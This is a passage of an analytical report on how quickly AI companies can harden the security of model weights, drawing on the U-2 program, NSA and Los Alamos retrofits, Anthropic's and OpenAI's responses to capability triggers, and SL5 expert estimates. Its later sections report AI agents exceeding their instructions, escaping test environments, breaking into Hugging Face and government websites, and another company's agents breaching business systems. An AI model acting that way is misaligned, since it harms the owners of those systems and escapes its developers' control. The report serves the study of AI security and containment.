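The U-2 was a new program, but it had a head start. Johnson had proposed the design months before the approval, his group had been building secret aircraft since 1943, and the CIA and the Air Force could supply people they had already investigated. The government also wrote its own rules, and the program faced no delay from Directive 705, which came more than half a century later.

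The U-2 took eight months to reach its first test flight, but it did not fly over the Soviet Union until July 4, 1956, more than 19 months after Eisenhower's approval. Soviet radar operators tracked that flight, to the CIA's disappointment, and Moscow protested within a week. From then until the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 in May 1960, the program was secret mainly from the American public. This history is good evidence that a small team can work quickly under strict rules, but much weaker evidence about whether those rules would have stopped a Soviet agent inside the team.

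### The NSA after Snowden

The National Security Agency had to tighten the rules for people who already worked there. In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents taken by Edward Snowden, a contractor who had worked as a system administrator in Hawaii. Administrators keep computers running, so they can often open or copy files they have no reason to read. Snowden had a Top Secret clearance, and the agency's fences and guards did not stop him.

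General Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, promised Congress that same month to introduce a two-person rule. Under this rule, an administrator can't enter a sensitive room or copy sensitive data unless a colleague takes part, so a thief needs an accomplice. In August, Alexander said the agency would cut its roughly 1,000 system administrators by about 90 percent, mostly by automating their work. The NSA included these measures in a program of 40 initiatives called Secure the Net.

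The Defense Department's inspector general checked seven of the 40, all concerning people with special access, and issued a classified report in August 2016. The *New York Times* obtained a censored copy through a lawsuit the following year.

| Measure | State in 2016 |
|---|---|
| Two-person control over data centers and machine rooms | Introduced, but staff did not consistently lock the server racks |
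| A second login check for system administrators | Introduced, but not for all high-risk users |
| Fewer users with special privileges | Not effectively reduced |
| Fewer people allowed to move data between systems | Not effectively reduced |
| Software to watch what privileged users do | Not fully in place |

The NSA, one of the world's most capable security organizations, still left some server racks unlocked three years after the most damaging leak in its history. Poor inventory was part of the problem, as it was at Google and the federal agencies. The NSA had kept its original list of privileged users by hand in a spreadsheet. Officials could not produce the list for auditors, so nobody could show how far the number of privileged users had fallen.

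The delay was understandable. When an agency removes an administrator's access, it must find someone else to do the work or rebuild the systems involved to automate it. A two-person rule doubles the labor for every task it covers. The other 33 initiatives may also have gone better. Still, the NSA had chosen insider access as its main problem, and it had money, legal authority and a workforce used to strict rules.

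In the same month as the report, FBI agents arrested Harold Martin, a contractor who had taken secret files home for about 20 years, partly while working at the NSA. He had kept doing this for three years after Snowden's leaks. Like the spies at wartime Los Alamos, Martin and Snowden had passed the checks meant to keep such people out.

### The 2004 halt at Los Alamos

An organization can also stop work until it has fixed its security. Los Alamos did this in July 2004, when it was a nuclear weapons laboratory with more than 10,000 workers. On July 7 an inventory check found that two removable disks of classified data were missing. A week later a laser injured a student's eye. On July 16 the director, Pete Nanos, suspended nearly all work at the laboratory, for both security and safety reasons. The energy secretary soon halted the use of such disks throughout the Department of Energy.

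Managers had to review each activity before it could restart. Low-risk work resumed within weeks, but the riskiest waited until early 2005, about seven months after the halt. GAO could not establish what the halt had cost because nobody had tracked the spending. *Stand-Down of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (GAO, 2005) reports two estimates, about $120 million from the laboratory and about $370 million from the federal agency overseeing it.

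In January 2005, investigators concluded that the missing disks had never existed. Staff had entered barcodes for a batch of disks in the inventory but had never made two of the disks. The laboratory had stopped work for months because of this error. An AI company that does not know how many copies of its weights exist could have a similar false alarm or miss a real loss.

The halt did lead to lasting changes. The laboratory moved its classified disks into central libraries where custodians checked them in and out, and over the following years it cut the number of disks from tens of thousands to a few thousand. It also began replacing computers that used removable disks with ones that did not. But in October 2006, police answering a call at a trailer park found hundreds of pages of classified documents, on paper and on a portable memory drive, that a contract worker had taken home from the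 laboratory. She had been able to plug the drive into a classified computer because the computer's port was open. The 2004 reforms had concentrated on the disks in the laboratory's inventory, which did not include this drive.

### New programs and retrofits

The U-2 team had strict secrecy working within months, while the NSA had not finished a narrower set of controls after three years. Much of the difference comes from who has access at the start. Bissell could decide whether to admit each person before that person knew anything. The NSA had to find out who already had access, then take it away from people whose daily work depended on it. Flank Speed, the Navy's new cloud service, had the same advantage over older military networks that the U-2 team had over the NSA.

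The comparison is still loose. The U-2 program had a few hundred people and the NSA tens of thousands. Historians judge the U-2 by when it flew, whereas auditors inspected the NSA's machine rooms and locks. An inspector visiting Lockheed in 1955 might also have found some open cabinets. Starting afresh is also a more reliable way to gain speed than to protect against insiders. Wartime Los Alamos was a fresh start, yet at least three people who worked there passed its secrets to the Soviet Union.

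Secrecy also distorts the record. An agency that tightened its controls in six months would have little reason to say so, and the NSA's failure became public only because a newspaper sued. There may be fast retrofits unknown to outsiders, and new programs that lost their secrets and never found out. The known cases support the modest conclusion that a few hundred people can begin work under strict rules within a year if their organization already has trusted staff, restricted land and a design to build.

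An AI company could gain some of that speed by giving its most dangerous models a separate program, much as the Navy did with Flank Speed. The program would have to be ready before training began, which in the 500-person example means starting almost two years earlier. If the company trained a model on its ordinary network and moved the weights afterward, a thief might already have a copy, and hundreds of employees outside the program would know how the company made the model.

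## What AI companies have done when their own triggers were reached

Anthropic and OpenAI have both reached their own triggers, and their responses are the most direct test of plans to raise security when a trigger is reached. In the clearest cases, the company said it could no longer rule out a dangerous capability or that one was on its way.

| Trigger | Immediate response | Longer work |
|---|---|---|
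| Anthropic, May 2025: cannot rule out that a model could help people make biological weapons | Stricter safeguards from the day of release | Preparation since at least October 2024 |
| OpenAI, August 2026: cannot rule out that a model could carry out major cyberattacks by itself | Pause in some internal work; two-week halt to one kind of training | Safer research systems; a new version of its safety policy |
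| Anthropic, November 2026: expects AI to double the pace of AI progress | Delay of at least six weeks in training its next model | Replacing outside software; moving more than 100 staff |

Almost everything known about these cases comes from the companies. Each company decides whether a model has reached a trigger, chooses the response, and can rewrite the policy that specifies which response each trigger requires.

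### ASL-3, from promise to activation

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and required a stricter level once a model could do certain dangerous things. ASL-2 applied to the models of the time. ASL-3 was for models that could, for example, give serious help to someone making a biological weapon. Its security requirements were mainly meant to stop criminals and other thieves without government backing from stealing the model's weights. In a review of the policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had wanted staff to treat these safeguards as requirements for launching and training new models, so that they would build the safeguards faster.

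Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections on May 22, 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, twenty months after promising them. In its announcement, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, the company said it had not established that the model crossed the biological threshold but could no longer rule it out.

The announcement mentioned more than 100 security controls. The best known is two-person approval for access to the weights, similar to the rule the NSA adopted after Snowden. According to its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026), the company planned to give no engineer standing access to the weights. An engineer who needed access would have to give a reason, confirm the request with a physical security device and get a colleague's approval. The engineer would then receive temporary access with only the permissions the task required.

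Another of the most important ASL-3 controls limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, as RAND recommended for SL4. This control was not yet at its intended strength when ASL-3 took effect. Anthropic called its first limits preliminary and expected to tighten them until even a thief who had broken into much of its network would struggle to get the weights out before being detected.

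The rest of the plan resembles what Google and Microsoft spent years on. It includes automatic scanning to inventory all software and a rule that staff computers may run only approved programs. Computers that miss critical updates lose access until they are updated. Anthropic also planned to set out fake model weights as bait for intruders and to search its offices for listening devices.

Anthropic published this plan in October 2024, seven months before the activation, and wrote that many of the measures were already in place. The work therefore took between seven and twenty months, depending on when it started. Anthropic met its deadline because it started before the trigger was reached. Karnofsky hoped if-then commitments would lead companies to prepare early in this way, but the case is poor evidence that a company could start at the trigger and still finish on time.

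Anthropic later judged that reaching the ASL-3 security standard had put a reasonable burden on its operations. It was a young company with few old systems, and the standard was not meant to stop attacks by the most capable states. Both facts probably made its job much easier than Google's.

### Testing for the trigger

Under its first policy, Anthropic was also supposed to design its tests with a safety margin, so that a model that triggered them would still need a sixfold increase in scale to become dangerous. In October 2024, the company reported that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this margin, and that its methods could not predict such margins with confidence. Some tests had also left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had badly underestimated its models, but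 errors like these can let a model gain a dangerous capability before the trigger is reached.

By early 2026, Anthropic's models were passing most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out, and the results were ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

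In May 2025, Anthropic was unsure whether its trigger had been reached and applied the safeguards anyway. For a plan that raises security only when a trigger is reached, acting too early is a safer mistake than acting too late, but Anthropic could do so only because its safeguards were ready. A company with nothing prepared would have had to stop for months over a danger it could not demonstrate.

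### A narrower standard, eight days before

On May 14, 2025, eight days before it activated the ASL-3 security standard, Anthropic issued version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it called a minor revision. The new version changed a footnote about which thieves the standard had to stop. The earlier footnote explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new one excluded all insiders working for a state and all other sophisticated insiders.

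Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, disagreed in a post on the forum LessWrong. He read the new text as no longer requiring protection against employees with access to systems that process the weights, a group that might include many people. He also objected that a company defeats the purpose of a requirement by quietly lowering it just before having to meet it.

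A reasonable argument for the change is that insiders are the hardest thieves to stop, as the Manhattan Project and the NSA both found, and a standard that claims to stop them but doesn't is misleading. But RAND's SL3, two levels below the top, is supposed to stop disgruntled employees, so leaving out capable insiders removes a threat that matters well before a company has to worry about elite spies. Because of the timing, outsiders also can't tell whether Anthropic could have met the original standard. The change may have shortened the lead time by removing the slowest part of the work.

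### Version 3.0 and the retreat from state-proof security

The next level of security was harder to reach. In March 2025, Anthropic set two thresholds for AI that does AI research. The lower was the ability to fully automate an entry-level researcher's work, and the higher was the ability to speed up AI development dramatically. A model at the higher threshold would have needed at least ASL-4 security, meant to protect its weights from states.

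Version 3.0, issued on February 24, 2026, removed that obligation. It separates the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt whatever its competitors do from those it thinks would keep the risks under control if the whole industry adopted them. Protection similar to RAND's SL4 moved to the second group, so Anthropic still recommends it but no longer promises to have it before going ahead alone.

Anthropic gave several reasons. Its thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected, which made them a weak basis for persuading others to act. Governments had moved slowly, and the political mood had shifted toward competition and growth. Anthropic also said that one company might be unable to put some of the higher safeguards in place alone, and cited RAND's judgment that SL5 was not currently possible and would probably need help from the national security community. Anthropic could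 have defined ASL-4 so loosely that it was easy to meet, but thought this would undermine the policy's purpose.

The point about SL5 is true but is not enough to justify dropping the promise, because RAND did not say the same of SL4. A better argument is that one company's security gives the public only limited protection. If Anthropic guards its weights at great expense while a competitor with an equally capable model does not, a foreign state can steal the competitor's instead. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead.

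Chris Painter, the policy director of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told the same magazine that he understood the change but worried about it. He feared that without fixed thresholds that force a response, the danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm. The Pentagon's zero-trust program gives his concern some support, because officials called it on track while its criteria for completion were vague.

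Anthropic replaced the old commitments with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published list of goals that it grades itself on but is not bound to meet. The table shows the goals most related to security and their status in the April 2, 2026 update, five weeks after the list first appeared.

| Goal | Status on April 2, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Launch ambitious research projects on "unprecedented levels of information security" | Launched; Anthropic replaced the goal with more detailed ones for each project |
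| Report on how new rules for keeping data could improve safeguards | Completed |
| Develop a way of attacking its own systems that finds more than the hundreds of outsiders it rewards for reporting flaws | Not listed as achieved |
| Keep central records of all critical AI development, and use AI to search them for threats and suspicious insiders | Not listed as achieved |

The two finished goals were the quick ones, since a company can launch a research project or write a report within weeks. The last goal will probably take much longer and matter more. Meeting it would give Anthropic the kind of records Microsoft lacked when it tried to trace its stolen key, and would let Anthropic watch for the insiders that version 2.2 had left out of the ASL-3 standard.

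### The second trigger

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy kept a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, described as a model able to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year." Readers found this unclear, so version 3.1 specified that overall AI capabilities must improve twice as fast. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough, because progress also depends on computing power and might not double as a result. Version 3.3, in force since May 26, 2026, revised the threshold for chemical and biological weapons, but Anthropic's summary of the changes lists none to the AI research threshold.

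Anthropic had expected this threshold to be hard to judge. In February 2026, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the earlier policy's lower research threshold, but said that ruling this out confidently was becoming harder and more subjective.

In early November, METR published an estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that METR had reviewed internal data and interviewed staff. On November 10, in a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on the progress it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

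A trigger based on expectation provides the kind of buffer Karnofsky recommended, but this one may have been small. By METR's estimate, which covers only tasks with clear goals, the doubling had already happened. Those tasks are easier for AI than open-ended research.

Under the 2025 policy, a model that dramatically accelerated AI development would have needed security meant to stop attacks by states. The old and new thresholds are worded differently, so Anthropic might have argued that it had not yet reached the old one. But nine months after giving up the commitment, the company was close enough to the old threshold that the difference in wording could have decided whether the commitment applied. If the *Financial Times* report of December 4 is right that Anthropic is at or just below SL3, the company could not have met the old requirement.

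### At least six weeks

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was delaying pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the key paragraph, in which Amodei wrote that the next generation of models would require better alignment and security "than we had at that time." Alignment means making a model behave as its developers and users intend. The paragraph doesn't mention the threshold that Anthropic had met 20 days earlier. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports Amodei's statement that the decision wasn't prompted by a security incident or a credible concern about one.

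Delaying pretraining, unlike delaying a launch, protects against theft, because nobody can steal weights that don't exist yet. The delay doesn't protect the models Anthropic already has, including those that help its staff do research.

Little is public about what the security team will do with the time. Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*, reports one project, replacing software components from other companies with code written at Anthropic. Attackers can enter a network through an outside component, as happened to SolarWinds' customers. Writing a replacement prevents attacks through that supplier's component, but the new code will have its own flaws, which nobody outside Anthropic will have looked for at first. The project is also a migration, and six weeks is very short compared with the two years or more that Microsoft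 needed to rebuild its signing system, though it may be enough for the most exposed components.

Staff numbers are a better measure of the effort. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff in recent months and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Most of the first group came from teams that train and run its models. They have been assigned indefinitely to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and Anthropic has not said how many are protecting model weights. People who build models know the systems that have to change, which should help them avoid breaking research tools, but they are less likely than security specialists to have defended against a foreign intelligence service.

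Amodei called six weeks a very substantial delay because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He said Anthropic would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory. Research continues during the pause, and Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the pause postpones dangerous capabilities by only a few days.

Keeping a promise to delay may cost a company less than it fears. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, less than two weeks after it went public. One day's share price is weak evidence, and a year-long delay might well have made the shares fall.

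### What outsiders can check

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked how anyone could tell whether the pause was real. He suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and be using the time for later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another commenter replied that after such a public statement, an employee would probably expose a fake pause. The risk of exposure deters a plain lie, but it is less of a deterrent against a pause that happens to suit the company's schedule.

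Anthropic's main response is to give outside evaluators access to the company. In September, Amodei (2026) promised "employee-like access" in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to evaluators who would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments. He called this the key step in making such commitments verifiable and compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Johnson (2026) names METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as the first evaluators in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

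These evaluators could probably confirm that pretraining has not started and that the staff have moved. They may be less able to judge whether the weights are harder to steal, since METR and SecureBio are best known for studying what models can do. The most useful check would be for a skilled team to try to steal the weights. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that the law provide for outside testing and auditing, which according to Deutscher would include simulated attacks on companies' protections for their weights. No such test of Anthropic's current defenses is public, so in January outsiders will have to rely largely on the company's own opinion that its security has improved enough.

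### OpenAI and the Critical threshold

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a threshold called Critical for several kinds of danger. In cybersecurity, a model reaches it if it can find and exploit severe, unknown flaws in real software without human help, or carry out complex attacks on well-defended targets. *OpenAI Flags Possible Critical Cybersecurity Risk in Upcoming Model, Tightens Controls* (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026) gives this definition and reports that OpenAI said on August 7 it could not rule out that an upcoming model, Astra, had such abilities.

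The company immediately paused some internal work on Astra to put stricter safeguards in place, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026). Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave a second reason for slowing down. In July, OpenAI's AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model*, reports that OpenAI had stopped one kind of training for Astra for two weeks and put later training plans on hold. Mia Glaese, who leads safety work at the company, said it was "very far from everything running back to normal."

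OpenAI paused quickly, but it had not worked out beforehand which safeguards and security controls it would need to build during the pause. The April 2025 version of its framework called for halting further development at the Critical level until the company had specified suitable ones. Anthropic had also left ASL-4 and the levels above it largely undefined. A company that waits to define its strongest protections needs extra lead time to design them. OpenAI was also rewriting the whole framework while it responded to the trigger, so outsiders could not be sure which standard it was trying to meet.

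On September 1, less than four weeks after the first warning, Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that Astra would soon be broadly released, but that only a limited group of testers would be able to use its full power. This kind of restriction takes little time and reduces misuse by customers, but it does not protect against someone who steals the weights, because a thief with a full copy can ignore the restriction.

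OpenAI also had to slow down more than once. In late September, it paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions and, in some cases, entered government websites without permission. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the company then held back a newer version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar." That model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, which made unauthorized behavior harder to control. On November 30, a few hours after Amodei's essay, OpenAI said it had also delayed its next flagship model. In its post, *People must remain in control of the future*, the company argued for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people.

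Most of these measures were meant to stop models from escaping, whereas RAND's levels are about protection against theft. Some controls do both. For example, a research system that blocks unapproved connections makes it harder for an agent to reach the internet and for an intruder to send weights out. Others, such as reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, do little against a spy. OpenAI's pauses show that a company can stop work within days, but they are weaker evidence about how fast it can protect its weights.

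OpenAI had tightened its protection against spies a year earlier. In July 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that the company had moved some of its technology onto computers with no outside connection, blocked internet connections unless staff had approval, installed fingerprint scanners on some rooms, and let fewer employees know about sensitive projects. The paper's sources said this work had sped up after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025, which OpenAI believed had drawn on answers from OpenAI's models. The trigger was apparently a competitor's product, not a threshold in the Preparedness Framework. Several of the reported measures are restrictions that a company can introduce within months.

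### Google DeepMind's recommendations

Google DeepMind linked its triggers to RAND's scale more directly than the other two. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommends a security level for each dangerous capability. It recommends protection similar to SL3 for a model that could substantially speed up AI research, and similar to SL4 for one that could fully automate it. Engineers can therefore work toward the recommended level before any model reaches the capability.

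However, Google presented these levels as recommendations for the whole industry, arguing that one company's security would do little good unless the others matched it. Anthropic adopted the same reasoning a year later. It has merit, but if every company waits for the others, none will have SL4 when its models need it.

Google also tests its models against an early-warning threshold set below the trigger. In 2025, it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached this threshold for help with cyberattacks, and that it was testing models more often and speeding up its safeguards in response. Google has published much less about how long particular upgrades took, so its lead times are unknown. Johnson lists Google among the companies whose models escaped internal test environments in the summer of 2026.

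### Switching off the internet

Anthropic responded to its containment failures with one of the fastest restrictions available. On July 30, 2026, it reported that Claude models had broken into real computer systems in three incidents. The models were taking security tests without their usual safeguards, and a mistake in another company's test environment had given them access to the internet. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described the incidents as partly "a failure of operational security."

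On October 9, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, Anthropic reported that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. The company had therefore suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. A company can do this in an afternoon, but it makes some tests less realistic, because the models will have to browse the web when customers use them.

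The two reports came more than two months apart. Anthropic made other changes in between, and it may have thought that correcting one faulty environment was enough, but the delay came almost entirely from deciding that such a broad restriction was necessary. A harden-on-trigger plan could save those weeks by specifying which restrictions take effect automatically after each kind of incident.

### Cathedral's intrusion

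The closest thing to an independent test of Anthropic's security was an intrusion the company had not invited. In October 2026, researchers at a security startup called Cathedral said that their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours, through another company's software, and had reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026). Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules for outside researchers who look for flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

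Anthropic said that the intruders had not reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. If so, the boundary around its most valuable systems held, and that matters most for protecting weights. But the test is weak evidence of the boundary's strength, because it is unclear whether Cathedral's agents tried to cross it. A startup that wants publicity has reason to stop once it has something to show, while a state would keep going.

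An intruder could also use the business systems to reach the weights, much as the Russian hackers who breached Microsoft found passwords in stolen emails to try elsewhere. Internal messages at an AI company might reveal who can approve access to the weights, and so which two employees an intruder would need to deceive.

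## Expert estimates for security against the most capable states

No AI company has shown that it has reached SL5, the level meant to stop the most capable states, so nobody can measure how long reaching it takes. The evidence is the judgment of people who have studied the attacks or are trying to build the defenses. In the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) assume that the attacker can mount an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

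### How RAND gathered its experts' opinions

RAND interviewed 32 people for its 2024 study. Fourteen worked at leading AI companies, eight of them in security, and another four had worked at such companies. The rest were six government security specialists, six prominent figures from the security industry and two experts on insider threats.

RAND asked experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely a single operation by each of five classes of attacker was to succeed using each of 38 ways to steal weights. The experts were told to assume the target was an average technology company with SL1 defenses. RAND showed them draft scores, collected corrections and held workshops where they could argue in person. Most experts commented on only a minority of the methods. RAND chose scores near the middle of the experts' opinions and rejected any claim that a known attack contradicted.

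The scores helped determine the level of each defense. If an attack scored 1 for everyone up to criminal gangs but 3 for leading state hackers, the defense against it went into SL4. The lists were then adjusted through further rounds of consultation.

This is a careful way to collect opinions about which attacks are possible, but RAND describes no similar procedure for estimating how long the defenses take to build, so its statements about timing are looser. It judged that SL5 was not possible in 2024 and would probably need help from the national security community, even though it had left out any measure that required novel research. Some of the equipment did not exist, such as a device that would hold the weights and answer queries without ever releasing them, as existing hardware does for cryptographic keys.

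RAND generally advised companies to get one level working well before paying for the next. It made an exception for companies that have to climb several levels within a few years. It advised them to start the slow items from the higher levels in parallel with the easier work, so they would be working on parts of SL5 before they had finished SL3.

### Where the experts disagreed

The experts gave similar answers about ordinary hacking, such as the use of stolen passwords and unpatched software. They differed much more about spies, break-ins, tampering with supplies, and attackers who read a computer's secrets from its power use or radio emissions. Even experts who wanted the same measures often disagreed about which of them would protect most.

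The two extreme views in RAND's study imply very different lead times. One is that SL3 measures would stop anyone, in which case a company needs only as long as it takes to reach SL3. Anthropic spent between seven and twenty months on its ASL-3 standard, which is similar to SL3 but leaves out many insiders. The other view is that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. No lead time would then be long enough, and a company could keep a dangerous model from such a state only by not having one.

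More discussion is unlikely to settle this disagreement, because the experts have seen different evidence. Many of the national security specialists told RAND that the vast majority of top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public. People who judge by published cases will therefore tend to underrate these attackers, and those who have seen the secret cases can't share them. This is a reason to give the pessimists somewhat more weight than the public record alone would justify.

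Experts strongly agreed on two points. Many independently stressed the need for sound basic infrastructure, which lets a security team see and control what is happening, and most regarded confidential computing as the next big step for protecting weights. A company can start on both without knowing which side is right about SL5.

### The source of "five years"

The most often repeated estimate, that SL5 would take five years, comes from the summary of RAND (2024). RAND wrote that developing and deploying the measures needed against the most capable attackers "may take significant time (e.g., five years)." It gave the number as an example, without a calculation.

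Others gradually dropped the qualification as they repeated the five-year figure. Jeffrey Ladish, who had worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022, drew on RAND's earlier interim report in his February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. He first said that "some of" the necessary research and development might take as long as five years, and added that he was not informed enough to know whether this was true. A few minutes later, he said that it could take five years to reach SL5. SecurityWeek's *AI Weights*, based partly on an interview with two of RAND's authors, reported that deploying the necessary measures could take five years. These repeated figures probably all come from the same parenthetical remark.

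In the same summary, RAND estimated that most of eight urgent security measures were feasible within about a year if the company made them a priority. This estimate is less famous but more useful for planning. The measures included moving all copies of the weights to a few monitored systems, giving fewer people access, and hiring skilled outsiders to attack the company as a real thief would. Confidential computing was the hardest of the eight.

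### A data center that gives up most of its functions

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) is more optimistic about inference, which means running a finished model rather than training one. It concludes that engineers could already build SL5 data centers for this purpose. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts connected by data diodes, devices that let data pass in only one direction. Engineers would prove mathematically that the most critical components behave as specified.

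This level of security requires a data center with few connections, fixed software and very few people allowed inside. The authors recommend it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and accept that it would not suit most other uses. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026), a set of slides partly by a RAND researcher, describes similar trade-offs. Its data center has no network, runs only intermittently, restricts what anyone can bring in and tolerates delays in its work. Comer and Young see limited benefit in adding controls to a general-purpose data center, which is the usual approach.

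This is compatible with RAND's 2024 judgment, which concerned systems that stay connected to the internet. An AI company depends on such connections and also has to train new models. The optimism is also about when work could start, and in August the authors were still urging others to begin detailed design and prototyping.

### The SL5 Task Force

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group founded in March 2025, wrote the draft standard based on nine months of workshops and research. Lisa Thiergart leads the group with Philip Reiner, who runs the Institute for Security and Technology, a research organization. About 100 engineers and security specialists contribute to the task force's technical work. The draft's acknowledgments include OpenAI's head of security, Anthropic's deputy head of security and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA.

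It aims to give AI companies the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to let them activate it within six months of deciding to. The Institute for Security and Technology's web page on the project, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, gives an activation time of three to six months. The dates are targets, not forecasts, and may already have slipped. In a May 2025 conference talk, *Security*, Thiergart gave the goal as "within the coming three years," which would end in May 2028. The later goal of 2028 or 2029 allows up to 19 months more, though it may only be worded less exactly.

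The Task Force's first draft concentrates on items that a company has to plan years ahead. Thiergart and colleagues warn that these "cannot be retrofitted on short notice when the need becomes urgent." The items fall into four main groups.

Buildings come first because everything else goes inside them. The draft adapts the government's rules for secure rooms to data centers and to any office from which staff can reach protected information. Those rules call for an unbroken barrier against eavesdropping. Inside it, racks that hold the most sensitive machines need their own shielding of 100 decibels, which cuts a signal's power by a factor of ten billion. A contractor can add some of this later, but a gap anywhere defeats the barrier, and closing one in a working data center means disturbing machines in use. The draft lets the company's own security chief approve the building, which avoids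 the wait for a government official but removes an outside check.

AI chips are probably the least flexible item. The draft requires chips that keep the weights encrypted until they are inside the chip, block access from the computer they are plugged into, run only approved code and resist physical tampering. Engineers have to design these features in before tapeout, when the finished design goes to the factory, because no amount of money can add them afterward. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the host computer's processor for some of this protection, and commercial chipmakers don't plan for attackers with physical access to the hardware. These features take years to develop, so the designs of many chips that will be sold in 2028 are probably already settled.

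A possible shortcut is to let existing chips run only a small set of programs that engineers have checked, alone and in combination, for ways they could leak data. This avoids waiting for a chipmaker but makes the company's own software harder to write.

Vetting is slow because the company has to build a program before it can check anyone properly. The draft sorts jobs into five levels of sensitivity. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modeled on the government's, and investigators interview people in the top two levels and their references. Only people at the highest level may enter the protected areas without an escort, and at least two of them must be there at all times. The company also needs lawyers to work out what it may ask and monitor in each place where it has employees.

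A private company can't see the records that government investigators use. The draft leaves open whether private vetting can be good enough for SL5. If it can't, companies may need classified contracts or a new law, and they can't speed up either. Thiergart considers ordinary US clearances too slow for the industry, and many researchers couldn't get one anyway. By some measures, nearly half of top-tier AI researchers are originally from China, according to AI Frontiers.

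Securing suppliers takes time because a company depends on firms it has no contract with. It has to list its critical components, examine the companies that make them, and get each supplier to impose the same rules on its own suppliers, sometimes four or five steps away. It also needs alternatives in case a supplier fails the examination. Ladish gives the example of the F-35 fighter, whose designs were stolen by Chinese hackers who broke into some of the less secure companies working on the plane and used them to reach others. Making everything in the United States would be safer, but Thiergart said in her talk that there was no time to move the supply chain there.

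Early planning may not help at all with some obstacles. The draft requires a company to keep the machines that hold the weights in one building, physically limit how fast data can leave, and move larger transfers on encrypted disks. A company that trains across several sites might be unable to continue doing so. Companies must also screen incoming data for hidden attacks on their models, but according to the draft, nobody yet knows how to do this reliably against a sophisticated attacker.

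### What the six months leave out

The six-month estimate covers the switch to SL5 once the buildings, chips, vetted staff and suppliers are in place, not the years spent preparing them. Suppose a company decides in January 2028 to adopt SL5. If everything is ready, it could finish by July. If it has not yet spoken to a chipmaker, and new chips take three years to design, make and install, it will not start the switch until January 2031.

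Keeping the option open also costs money. A company would have to own shielded buildings before it needed them, though it could use them for ordinary work in the meantime. The draft calls for new staff checks every 13 to 18 months, so a company that vetted its staff once and then waited three years for a trigger would have to vet them again.

Nobody has tried the switch, and six months would be quick compared with earlier cases. Even with a new building, the company would have to migrate its software and researchers into a network with no outside connections. Google and Microsoft spent years on less strict migrations, although they moved whole companies rather than one part. A trial run with an ordinary model would show whether six months is realistic.

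### A national sprint

*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 study, proposes that the US government take on much of the preparation. The proposal, published by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, calls for a two-to-three-year program led by the White House and involving the Defense Department, the NSA, the Energy Department and other agencies.

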